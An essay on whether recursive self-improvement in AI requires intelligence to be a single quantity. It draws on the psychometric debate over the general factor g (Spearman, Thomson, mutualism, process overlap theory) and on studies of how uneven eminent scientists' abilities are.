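# Is a single axis of intelligence needed for recursive self-improvement, and what do uneven abilities show?

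## Recursive self-improvement and the terms of the dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system helps build a more capable system, which then does the same. The systems are nearly always artificial intelligence (AI) programs, and they help with the research that produces better AI programs. Some people who study the process expect it to speed up, because each new system would be a better researcher than the last. Some critics think this expectation rests on a mistake, because intelligence is not one thing that a machine could have more and more of. They point to great scientists who were poor at other tasks.

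### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, made the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
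2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design even better machines.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good moves quickly from step 4 to step 5. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the reasoning that connects them. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, and so more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and if each machine does what it can, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

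The first three steps need no scale of intelligence, because a machine that beats everyone at every activity also beats them at machine design. The difficulty is the word "better" in step 4, which doesn't specify what the successors are better at. They have to be better at designing machines, or the process stops. The phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests that they improve at everything together. Good's earlier and shorter version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), doesn't mention every intellectual activity. It only requires a machine "good enough" for people to set it to work designing an even better one.

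The term "recursive self-improvement" is newer than the argument. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls self-improvement recursive when it increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets better at chess, but not at improving chess programs.

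Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do for a process to count as recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it for everything from cases where people still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes gains that quickly fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows for a loop that runs through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, with no single program rewriting itself. On that account, the loop is recursive because each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. Showing that AI does a growing share of the work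 is not enough to show that this is happening.

The choice of definition matters for a dispute about uneven abilities because people who remain in the loop can do whatever the machine does badly. A machine that works alone has to manage every necessary step, including the ones it is worst at. This section opened with the broad definition, and by that standard the process has probably begun. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds that some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research. He adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure how far AI has automated the work.

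### The objection

Mathematical models of the process show plainly where a single quantity comes in. In the common form that Ord sets out, the letter A stands for the cognitive capability of an AI system, and the speed at which A grows depends on how large A already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds its own growth. A grows exponentially if r is 1 and more slowly if r is between 0 and 1. If r is above 1, A approaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real system would get there. The equation assumes that capability can be represented by a single quantity, A. Ord calls measuring intelligence extremely thorny, and he notes that several recent models avoid the problem by using A to represent computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power yields. He points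 out that such a model strictly describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion.

Critics object that there is no quantity for A to stand for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that if nobody can place intelligences in a linear order on a graph's vertical axis, then whatever grows exponentially on that graph cannot be intelligence. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive work into types of task, gives each type a weight and calculates a total. This Model X might give a system a score of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different score. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing and seems to show intelligence, but it is far from clear that this skill and solving verbal puzzles are parts of one thing. Critics of self-improvement, including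 the technology writer Kevin Kelly, argue that if there is no single quantity, a machine cannot have more of it than its maker or pass on still more to its successor. They treat the brilliant scientist who is hopeless at ordinary tasks as proof that even in people the supposed quantity is not one thing. Chalmers takes the worry seriously enough to restate his argument without the notion of intelligence.

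### Tasks, scores, profiles and axes

Both sides use the word "intelligence" for several different things, and a few plainer terms help keep them apart. A *task* is any activity where we can tell better performance from worse. A *score* is a number that records how well a person or system did at a task. An *ability profile* is the list of a person's or system's scores on many tasks. Here are the profiles of three invented people on four tasks, each scored out of 100.

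| | Algebra | Essay writing | Map reading | Remembering faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Boris | 60 | 65 | 70 | 85 |
| Chen | 50 | 55 | 45 | 35 |

Each row is a profile. Ada's profile, with excellent algebra and a poor memory for faces, is the most like that of the scientist in the critics' story.

An *axis of ability* is a dimension for ranking people or systems by their scores. The simplest axis is the average of each row, which puts Boris first with 70, Ada second with 65 and Chen last with about 46. An employer who cares mostly about mathematics might instead count algebra three times, which puts Ada first with about 73 and Boris second with about 67. The scores give no reason to prefer either set of weights, which is a small example of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint. But Chen scores below both of the others on every task, and so stays last under any positive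 weights. The scores therefore determine only part of the ranking, and the rest depends on the choice of weights. Psychologists can derive weights from the pattern of the scores themselves, and the resulting axis is called the general factor, or g.

Public argument over AI already relies heavily on axes of this kind. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study so far of AI research at that company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but not the headline figure. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Those scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities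 Index, which merges results on many tests into one number. Anyone who denies that there is a single quantity to increase should want to know what this number measures.

A profile also covers only the tasks that someone has managed to score. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that benchmarks assess only problems that fit on a test, typically those with answers a computer can check automatically. He argues that systems that improve at such problems are not necessarily improving in the other ways that self-improvement requires. The table may therefore be missing the columns that matter for self-improvement.

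The last term, *theory of reasoning*, means an account of how a reasoner turns evidence and goals into beliefs and choices, and it does not belong in the table. Such a theory might hold that Ada and Boris both start with several guesses and shift their confidence towards whichever best fits what they see, whether Ada is looking for a mistake in a line of algebra or Boris is trying to place a face at a party. The theory could be correct about both of them on all four tasks without implying which of them reasons better.

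### Three questions

With these terms in hand, the claim that "intelligence is one thing" breaks up into three separate claims, and each answers a different question.

- **Do scores correlate across individuals?** That is, do the people or systems that score high on one task tend to score high on the others? In the table, algebra and essay writing put the three people in the same order, while algebra and memory for faces do not. Three people are of course far too few to establish anything.
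- **Does one theory of reasoning cover all the tasks?** Here one asks how the reasoner gets from evidence to answer, and whether the account has to change when the task does.
- **Does some capacity feed back into its own production?** A capacity does so if having more of it makes a system better at building systems that have it. No arrangement of the table could answer this, since none of its columns records how good anyone is at building a more capable Ada.

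The example of the uneven scientist is evidence about ability profiles, so it bears most directly on whether scores correlate. The critics use it to draw a conclusion about feedback, which requires some connection between ability profiles and feedback. An enthusiast who infers an intelligence explosion from correlated test scores needs such a connection too.

Correlated scores across abilities do not show that a system can produce more intelligent successors. Chalmers reports a widely held view that, in people, g correlates with many different cognitive capacities. Yet people normally create human-level intelligence by having babies, which is not obviously what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to yield more intelligent results. Having better sex, he observes, does not produce more intelligent children. Each generation may hand down more knowledge than it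 received, but parents do not design better brains for their children. Correlated scores also would not establish a common theory of reasoning. If childhood illness lowered some people's performance on everything, algebra and memory for faces would correlate across the population even if the two worked on entirely different principles.

A single definition of intelligence across all tasks also leaves open whether intelligence has a single scale and whether more of it would help a system improve itself. For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, a system has general intelligence to the degree that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. By this definition, a chess program, which works in only one domain, has far less general intelligence than a person. But the definition gives no reason to expect scores on different tasks to line up, and they deny that anyone could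 combine all possible goals and environments into one scale without weighting them arbitrarily. Using information well also doesn't imply an ability to improve oneself, since a dolphin that did it superbly would be no closer to building a better dolphin. The definition falls short of a theory of reasoning because it doesn't specify how a system turns information into a choice, but adding that detail would not supply a single scale or the engineering knowledge the dolphin lacks.

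Finally, feedback can occur even when the product has no intelligence. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay prompted by METR's study, takes its title from Iron Age metalsmiths, who used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it. Railways similarly carried the equipment and materials for laying more railway. Iron does not reason, and it has no set of abilities whose scores could correlate. The essay calls the smiths' use of iron "weak recursion" because the smiths supplied the plans and the labour. In "strong recursion", a technology would autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which has never happened as far as anyone knows.

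The smiths' loop produced more and better iron, and anything else that improved did so because it depended on iron. A self-improving AI system would raise the same issue of what else improves. Chalmers suggests that programming ability might feed back into its own production, since better programmers could plausibly write programs that are even better at programming. He treats the question of which other abilities would improve with it as a separate one, and finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would improve than that the capacity to be happy would.

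## The general factor: what a single axis of ability is

Chalmers left open which other abilities would rise along with skill at programming. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying a related question, whether people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. On the whole they do, but psychologists still dispute why. Enthusiasts for recursive self-improvement may be too quick to assume that the cause is a single mental capacity that a machine could have more of.

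### Spearman's finding

The English psychologist Charles Spearman first described the pattern in 1904. He tested 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He measured how small a difference they could detect between two tones, two weights or two shades. He judged their intelligence by exam rankings, teachers' opinions and, for common sense outside school, what the oldest village children thought of their peers. Then he worked out how closely the rankings agreed.

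Spearman expressed the agreement as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores match perfectly, and 0 means the average score on one test is the same however people did on the other. If the correlation is 0.5, people who are one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average on one test are, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the other. These are his figures for the preparatory school, which had 37 boys.

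| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

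Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman also noticed that the subjects keep nearly the same order in every column, with classics at the top and music at or near the bottom. A single common factor would produce this order. If each test reflects the factor to some degree, called its *loading*, and otherwise reflects only things specific to that test, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A test with a high loading therefore correlates relatively well with all the others. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put the loadings at 0.99 for classics and 0.70 for music.

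Spearman's boldest claim rests on his correction for measurement error. Such error lowers a correlation, so he divided each correlation by a figure for how well repeated measurements of the same thing agreed. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, while the man's repeated attempts correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives almost exactly 1, the correct result because they had aimed at the same bands. He had already used the method to correlate what pitch discrimination and musical talent had in common with what his four measures of intelligence had in common. One formula gave 1.04 and another gave 0.96. He averaged them to 1.00 and concluded that the common element was the same.

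No true correlation can exceed 1, so the calculation still contained some error. The positive manifold doesn't depend on the correction, and it has held up much better. Spearman was more cautious about its cause than his reputation suggests. He attributed it to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", whose nature he left out of his paper. He also expected exceptions, and mentioned that the school's best musician was far from its best scholar. Spearman thought this general factor, g, tapped a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*.

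### From correlations to an axis

A small example shows how a general factor comes out of a table of correlations. Imagine four tests, every pair of which correlates at 0.5. The table, or matrix, is:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If we rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4. The simplest method of extraction, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of tests on which people differ most. It does this by finding sets of weights that the correlation matrix only scales by a constant. The constant is called an *eigenvalue*, and it equals the variance along that dimension.

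With equal weights, (1, 1, 1, 1), each row of the matrix gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the matrix multiplies the weights by 2.5. It multiplies weights that contrast one test with another, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), by 0.5, and there are three independent contrasts of this kind. The eigenvalues are therefore 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 4, so the first dimension accounts for 2.5 / 4 = 62.5% of the variance. In this example it is the average of the four tests, because the tests all correlate equally with one another.

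This percentage is easy to over-interpret because it depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. When k tests all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r, and its share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/k. If the correlation is 0.5, the share falls from 62.5% with four tests to 52.5% with twenty. The four-test figure is 12.5 points above 50% because principal component analysis mixes in variance specific to the individual tests. Factor analysis separates out that variance. It gives each test a loading of about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, and so attributes exactly half of the variance to the common factor. Both methods' figures summarize how strongly the tests correlate.

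Real tests correlate about as strongly as these imaginary ones. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) summarises research in which the average correlation across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. The pattern appears in many human cultures and in dogs, deer and orangutans, and the paper's own study reports a similar pattern in AI systems. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual human share at about 40%. By either estimate, at least half of the variation in people's scores lies outside the general factor.

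Factor extraction takes its weights from the correlations between tests, which partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any choice of weights is arbitrary. The choice of tests still matters, because a factor drawn from ten algebra tests and one test of memory for faces would mostly reflect algebra. In practice, though, psychologists' batteries agree closely. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites a comparison in which independently constructed batteries gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. He also notes that g strongly predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. The axis is therefore far from arbitrary for people and for the kinds of task psychologists put in their batteries, but this evidence doesn't extend to tasks that no battery includes.

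### Abilities below the general factor

Much of the remaining variation is shared within groups of similar tests. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a survey of factor-analytic studies that arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and short-term memory in the middle, and g at the top. A later version, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, has about 16 broad abilities. Spearman had already found this kind of grouping when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. What the Latin exercises shared correlated at 0.86 with what the French ones shared. Because the correlation was below 1, each pair also shared something specific to its language.

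In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone proposed several primary mental abilities, which he thought mattered more than a general factor. He and later Howard Gardner objected that a general factor merges abilities that are informative on their own. Two people with the same g score can differ greatly in verbal and spatial ability, and a school or employer may care more about that difference than about g.

Thurstone's position has some empirical support. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) gave 101 young adults nine tests of speed, memory for events and working memory, which is the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. They compared the observed correlations with two simplified versions, one treating the three broad abilities as wholly independent and the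 other treating them as a single ability. The observed pattern was at a statistical distance of 0.80 from the first and 11.36 from the second, so in that sample, assuming one ability distorted the data far more than assuming three unrelated ones. But the three abilities did correlate, and a second round of factor analysis on correlated abilities produces a general factor above them. Carroll's layered model can therefore accommodate most of Thurstone's position.

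Gardner's 1983 argument for several separate intelligences, including musical intelligence, is harder to reconcile with a general factor. Spearman's table counts somewhat against it, since musical talent correlated with every school subject at 0.51 or more. But at a correlation of 0.51, each ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other, and the data came from a few boys at one school. Gardner's list also includes abilities that are difficult to test on paper, such as understanding other people. Positive correlations among the tests psychologists have written cannot establish that those abilities also correlate with the rest.

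### Different causes, same correlations

Krakauer distinguishes two things that people call g. *Psychometric g* is the statistical dimension calculated from a table of correlations between test scores. *Psychological g* would be a real capacity in the mind that makes the tests correlate. The first doesn't imply the second, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same table.

The most obvious mechanism is a common cause. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and something specific to the test, each contributing half the variance. Any two tests will then correlate at 0.5, because the general ability accounts for half the variance in both.

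Godfrey Thomson, an educational psychologist, showed that no such cause is necessary. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with the presence or absence of a general ability. He based his argument partly on artificial test scores that he generated by throwing dice, so he knew what caused them. In his sampling model, the mind has a very large number of small processes, and each test draws on a random selection of them.

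Suppose there are 1,000 independent processes, and people vary equally in the strength of each. A test uses each process with probability p = 0.5, and a person's score is the total strength of the processes the test uses.

1. Each test uses about 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 processes.
2. Two tests share about 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 processes.
3. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the variance of one test, so it is about 250 / 500 = 0.5.

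For any number of processes N, the calculation gives Np² / Np = p. Four such tests reproduce the matrix above, apart from small random departures, and the first eigenvalue is again about 2.5. About 62 of the 1,000 processes are in all four tests. With twenty tests, the correlations stay at 0.5, but there is only about one chance in a thousand that any process is in all of them.

The model also reproduces the regular order among correlations that had impressed Spearman. If one test uses each process with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, the two tests correlate at √p₁ × √p₂. A single common factor also makes each correlation a product of two loadings. *A Sampling Theory of Ability* (2016), a reissued textbook chapter, reports that artificial data with no general factor met Spearman's criterion for one.

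Later statisticians have largely sided with Thomson on this point. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares the two models, calls them "statistically indistinguishable" even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. A notebook entry, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, suggests a possible way to tell them apart. A model with fewer factors than tests confines people's error-free scores to a flat surface within the space of possible scores, while Thomson's model does not. The entry is by a writer who isn't certain that checking for this restriction would work.

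Tredoux (2025), another critic of Thomson, points out in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson himself declined to offer the model as an accurate description of how the mind physically works, and argues that it restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. The two models are nearly equivalent mathematically, but they propose different causes. Someone who wanted to raise all of a person's abilities at once would have to change one thing under Spearman's model and many under Thomson's.

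A third mechanism, *mutualism*, works through development. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out independent and then help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, for instance, and reading gives her more to reason with. In the simplest version, each ability eventually settles at a level given by

xᵢ = Kᵢ + m × (the sum of the other abilities)

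Here Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach without help, and m is the strength of the help. If the four values of K are independent and have equal variance, the abilities have nothing in common at the start. When m is about 0.16, the four abilities end up correlated at 0.5, which gives the same matrix as before.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published the fourth account, *process overlap theory*, in 2016. Like Thomson, they explain correlations by shared processes, but in their theory tests draw on some processes more often than others. A great many tests use general processes, mainly the executive ones that control attention and working memory. Other processes serve only one domain, such as language or spatial tasks. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that on this theory no single process is necessary for every item on every test, so there is no general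 ability.

*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, under this theory, a strong process can make up for a weak one within the same specific domain, but the general processes can't make up for each other. For example, a puzzle might require a person to ignore a distraction and remember an earlier step. If she manages the first 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and the two are independent, she can solve at most 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of such puzzles. A better memory for words would not help. Her trouble remembering earlier steps would lower her scores on many unrelated tests, and across a population such weaknesses would make the scores correlate.

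### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Since the correlations fit all four accounts, choosing between them requires other evidence. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports objections to Thomson's sampling model from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. In that model, a narrow test that uses few processes should have a low loading on g, but some narrow tests have high loadings. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share most of their processes, but the two often correlate only modestly. If abilities overlap as much as the model implies, brain damage should weaken many of them, but it sometimes causes a very specific deficit. Process overlap theory answers the first objection better, because a narrow test can still depend heavily on attention.

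The same paper raises a serious difficulty for the common-cause explanation. After a century of research, researchers still don't agree on what g is or how it operates in the brain. The paper allows that common causes, sampling and mutualism may all play a part.

If Thomson was right about overlap, tests that correlate strongly should use more of the same parts of the brain. In *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences in human intelligence test performance*, Soreq, Violante and colleagues (2021) scanned 60 young adults as they did 12 tasks from an intelligence test. They compared the scans with how closely scores on the tasks were related among more than 60,000 people. Tasks with more closely related scores tended to activate more similar brain areas, with a correlation of 0.63. Over half of the active locations were active in at least nine of the tasks.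 Even so, a program could tell from the scans which of the 12 tasks someone was doing 74% of the time, against 8.3% by chance.

These results fit sampling, but they are weaker evidence against a common cause than they look. The researchers defined similarity by the tasks' positions on three uncorrelated factors (visuospatial ability, reasoning and verbal reasoning). So the finding helps explain why certain tests cluster, but it is less help in explaining why all of them correlate. Someone who believed in a real g with Carroll's broad abilities beneath it would also expect similar tasks to use similar areas.

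Larger studies of g itself have not found it in one place in the brain. Buchanan and colleagues analysed scans of 38,824 people and found that g was associated with the strength of connections at 72 of 85 brain regions, in every lobe. The associations were small, and brain size may account for much of them, because the average fell from 0.10 to 0.03 when the researchers adjusted for the volume of the regions. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), a study of 831 young adults, likewise links g to several networks and to weak, long-range connections between them. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* reports a somewhat more local result. Intelligence was unrelated to how well connected regions were overall, but was related to how widely certain frontal and parietal regions connected with different systems.

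A single "intelligence centre" in the brain now looks very unlikely, but this evidence doesn't rule out a single cause of g, because one cause could affect the whole brain. If some people's nerve fibres carried signals better everywhere, g would be associated with connections throughout the brain, much as Buchanan and colleagues found. Comparing adults at one time is also a poor test of mutualism, which is a claim about how abilities develop. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same children for years and see whether a gain in one ability comes before gains in the others, and whether the correlations between abilities strengthen as the children grow.

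### Differences between people and processes within a person

More basically, g summarizes how people differ, so something that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it, however essential it is to the mind. If every car in a race had an identical engine, engine power would explain none of the differences in lap times, though no car could finish without it. Conversely, genes differ between people but hardly change within one person from day to day, so they can contribute to g without explaining why someone is sharper on some days than others.

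*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that the usual theory of general intelligence treats g, which comes from comparing people, as something at work inside each of them. Schmiedek and colleagues tested whether the pattern found between people matches the pattern within each person. Their 101 participants took nine tests on about 100 separate days over roughly six months, so the researchers could calculate correlations between the tests for each person from the daily variation in that person's scores.

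The tables differed from person to person, and all of them differed reliably from the table made by comparing people. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, especially after the researchers removed the long-term trends from practice. Speed then had almost no relation to the general factor, with a loading of −0.06, compared with 0.27 between people. With the trends removed, correlations between people predicted someone's daily ups and downs on almost all the tests no better than guessing that person's own average.

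Day-to-day fluctuations are imperfect evidence of how a mind works, because they are smaller than the differences between people and may reflect sleep or motivation more than ability. Working memory was also closely tied to the general factor in both kinds of table, which fits process overlap theory. But the study does show that researchers can't infer the structure of one person's mind directly from how scores correlate across people, though psychologists and neuroscientists often do this.

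These explanations predict different effects when someone improves one ability. If a real general ability causes the 0.5 correlations among the four tests, raising it by one standard deviation raises every score by about 0.71 of a standard deviation, but practising the skills peculiar to one test doesn't improve the other three scores. In Thomson's model, strengthening one of the thousand processes by the same amount adds about 0.04 to the tests that use it. With mutualism, raising the level that one ability would reach without help from the others eventually adds about 0.9 to that ability and 0.2 to each of the others. A single axis therefore doesn't establish a single mechanism, and we can't predict from the correlations alone what else will improve when one ability does.

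## The argument from great scientists with weak abilities

The critics who point to great scientists skip these correlations and argue from individual people. Set out in full, their argument has four steps.

1. Some exceptional scientists were weak at other mental tasks.
2. If a single ability lay behind all reasoning, those scientists would have been strong at everything.
3. So there is no unified theory of intelligence.
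4. So recursive self-improvement has no single thing to improve.

Step 1 is a claim about what scientists are like, and step 2 is about what we should expect if there is a single ability. Test scores are relevant to both. Step 3 moves from abilities to theories of reasoning, which are different enough to need their own discussion.

"Weak" in step 1 can mean weak compared with a person's other abilities or weak compared with other people. A physicist who is brilliant at mathematics and merely good at languages is weak at languages only in the first sense, and nearly everyone has weaknesses of that kind. The argument is persuasive because of the suggestion that some great scientists were weak compared with ordinary people, which is much harder to document.

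### How uneven scientists are

The best evidence on eminent scientists comes from the psychologist Anne Roe, who tested 64 of them in the United States in the years after the Second World War. Panels of experts in each field chose the candidates, and she tested 20 biologists, 22 physicists and 22 social scientists (Roe 1952). Refusal rates were 13% for biologists, 27% for physicists and 22% for social scientists (Roe 1953). Anyone who expected to do badly had a reason to refuse, so her results may miss a few weaknesses.

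Roe (1949), in *Psychological Examinations of Eminent Biologists*, reports that no existing test was hard enough for eminent scientists, so she built her own from difficult verbal, spatial and mathematical problems. The physicist Steve Hsu, in his blog post *Annals of psychometry* (2008), gives the results on the usual IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
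|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical | 128 | 154 | 194 |

The highest figures don't deserve much trust. The conversion to IQ relies on doctoral students who took both Roe's tests and standard ones, and few if any of them can have been at the level of her best scientists. A score of 194 should occur about once in five billion people, yet two geneticists and a psychologist reached it. The lowest scores involve much less extrapolation, and they matter more for step 1. The lowest score by any of the 64 on any test was 121, which only about 8% of the general population would equal or beat. Roe didn't give the mathematical test to the physicists as a group because the few who tried it found it too easy. She therefore found nobody who was weak by ordinary standards on these three kinds of problem.

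The scientists differed a good deal from one another. These are their median raw scores by field, which can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| | Verbal | Spatial | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physicists | 64.2 | 13.8 | – |
| Anthropologists | 61.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Psychologists | 57.7 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| Biologists | 56.6 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Experimental physicists | 46.6 | 11.7 | – |

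The anthropologists ranked second on the verbal test and last on the other two. The experimental physicists did well on the spatial test but ranked last on the verbal test, and they included the only two people with verbal scores in the 120s. Age may explain part of the physicists' spatial lead, since spatial scores fell with age and the physicists were somewhat younger than the rest.

Roe's subjects were famous, but the geneticist John Gibson tested ordinary working scientists, 157 men aged 25 to 34 who held science posts at the University of Cambridge. *Biological Aspects of a High Socio-Economic Group* (Gibson, 1970) reports that their IQs ranged from 110 to 141 and averaged 126.5. About 15% scored below 118, the usual borderline for passing the 11+, the exam that decided which English children went to grammar school. Some of these scientists had failed the 11+ as boys and reached university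 by less orthodox routes.

In the second part of that study, Gibson and Mascie-Taylor (1973) separated the verbal from the non-verbal tests. The scientists averaged about 128 on the verbal tests and 121 on the non-verbal ones, such as arranging pictures and copying patterns with blocks, whereas the two averages would be equal in the general population. The gap was similar in every discipline, from agriculture (average IQ 121.6) to mathematics (130.4). This is some evidence against the popular picture of scientists as good with shapes and poor with words, although the verbal half of the test includes arithmetic.

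An older claim about a more basic ability, mental imagery, has been disputed. In about 1880 Francis Galton, a pioneer of psychological measurement, asked scientists how vividly they could picture things such as their breakfast table. He reported that most of those he first asked said mental imagery was unknown to them. If he was right, many eminent reasoners lacked an ability that most people take for granted. But Brewer and Schommer-Aikins (2006) repeated the survey in *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* and found no scientists who entirely lacked imagery. They also re-examined Galton's data and concluded that it did not support his claim.

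Studies that follow gifted children into adulthood support step 1 better, at least in its relative sense. The psychologists Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2007 on 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1% on the SAT, a college entrance test, by age 13. They had followed these people for more than 25 years. The children's total scores helped predict how much they would achieve, and the difference between their mathematical and verbal scores, which the psychologists called *tilt*, predicted the field they would achieve it in. Those stronger in mathematics more often obtained patents or university posts in science, while those stronger with words more often published novels or taught in the humanities. We should therefore expect some unevenness in scientists, because it helps steer people into science.

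Spatial ability makes the profiles even more uneven. Lubinski and colleagues followed up 563 people who had scored in the top 0.5% on the SAT at 13, and found that their early spatial scores helped predict later creative work beyond what their SAT scores predicted. In Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation* (2013), Lubinski estimates that the usual searches for gifted children, which look for high mathematical and verbal scores, miss about half of those in the top 1% for spatial ability. The children they miss evidently don't score high enough in either subject to stand out.

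The most extreme profiles belong to people with savant syndrome, who have a serious developmental disability or brain injury together with one outstanding skill. Some can name the day of the week for any date, play a piece of music after a single hearing, or draw a building accurately from memory. They show that a person can score very high on one task and very low on most others. To explain the related case of calculating prodigies, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander speculates on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that everyone's brain may have the power to multiply ten-digit numbers, but that most people can use it for this purpose only laboriously and indirectly. Savants are rarely great scientists, and their skills tend to be narrow. Research requires people to choose a problem, follow other people's results, test a guess and explain the outcome, so one outstanding skill is unlikely to be enough.

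### Feynman, Shockley, Einstein and Poincaré

The public argument rarely mentions Roe or Gibson. It relies on stories about famous people, and these vary a lot in quality.

The best-known story is about Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who is said to have had an unremarkable IQ. Slate Star Codex's *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017) gives his school score as 124, while Discover's *Richard Feynman's intelligence*, an interview with Hsu, gives it as 125 and says that Feynman reported it himself. So the evidence is one man's memory of a childhood test, with nothing to show what the test contained. The evidence of his mathematical ability is much firmer. He joined his university's team for the Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult mathematics exam, at short notice and got the highest score in the country.

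Hsu offers a reconstruction of Feynman's score in *Annals of psychometry*. If the school test could not measure anything above about 135, and Feynman reached that limit in mathematics but scored 115 on the verbal part, his average would have been about 125. This is plausible, but Hsu chose the numbers to fit. Even without this explanation, a score of 124 would not show weak ability. It would put Feynman in the top 6% of the population and only about four points below the average of 127.7 that Gibson and Mascie-Taylor report for Cambridge physicists, though the comparison is rough because he took a different test.

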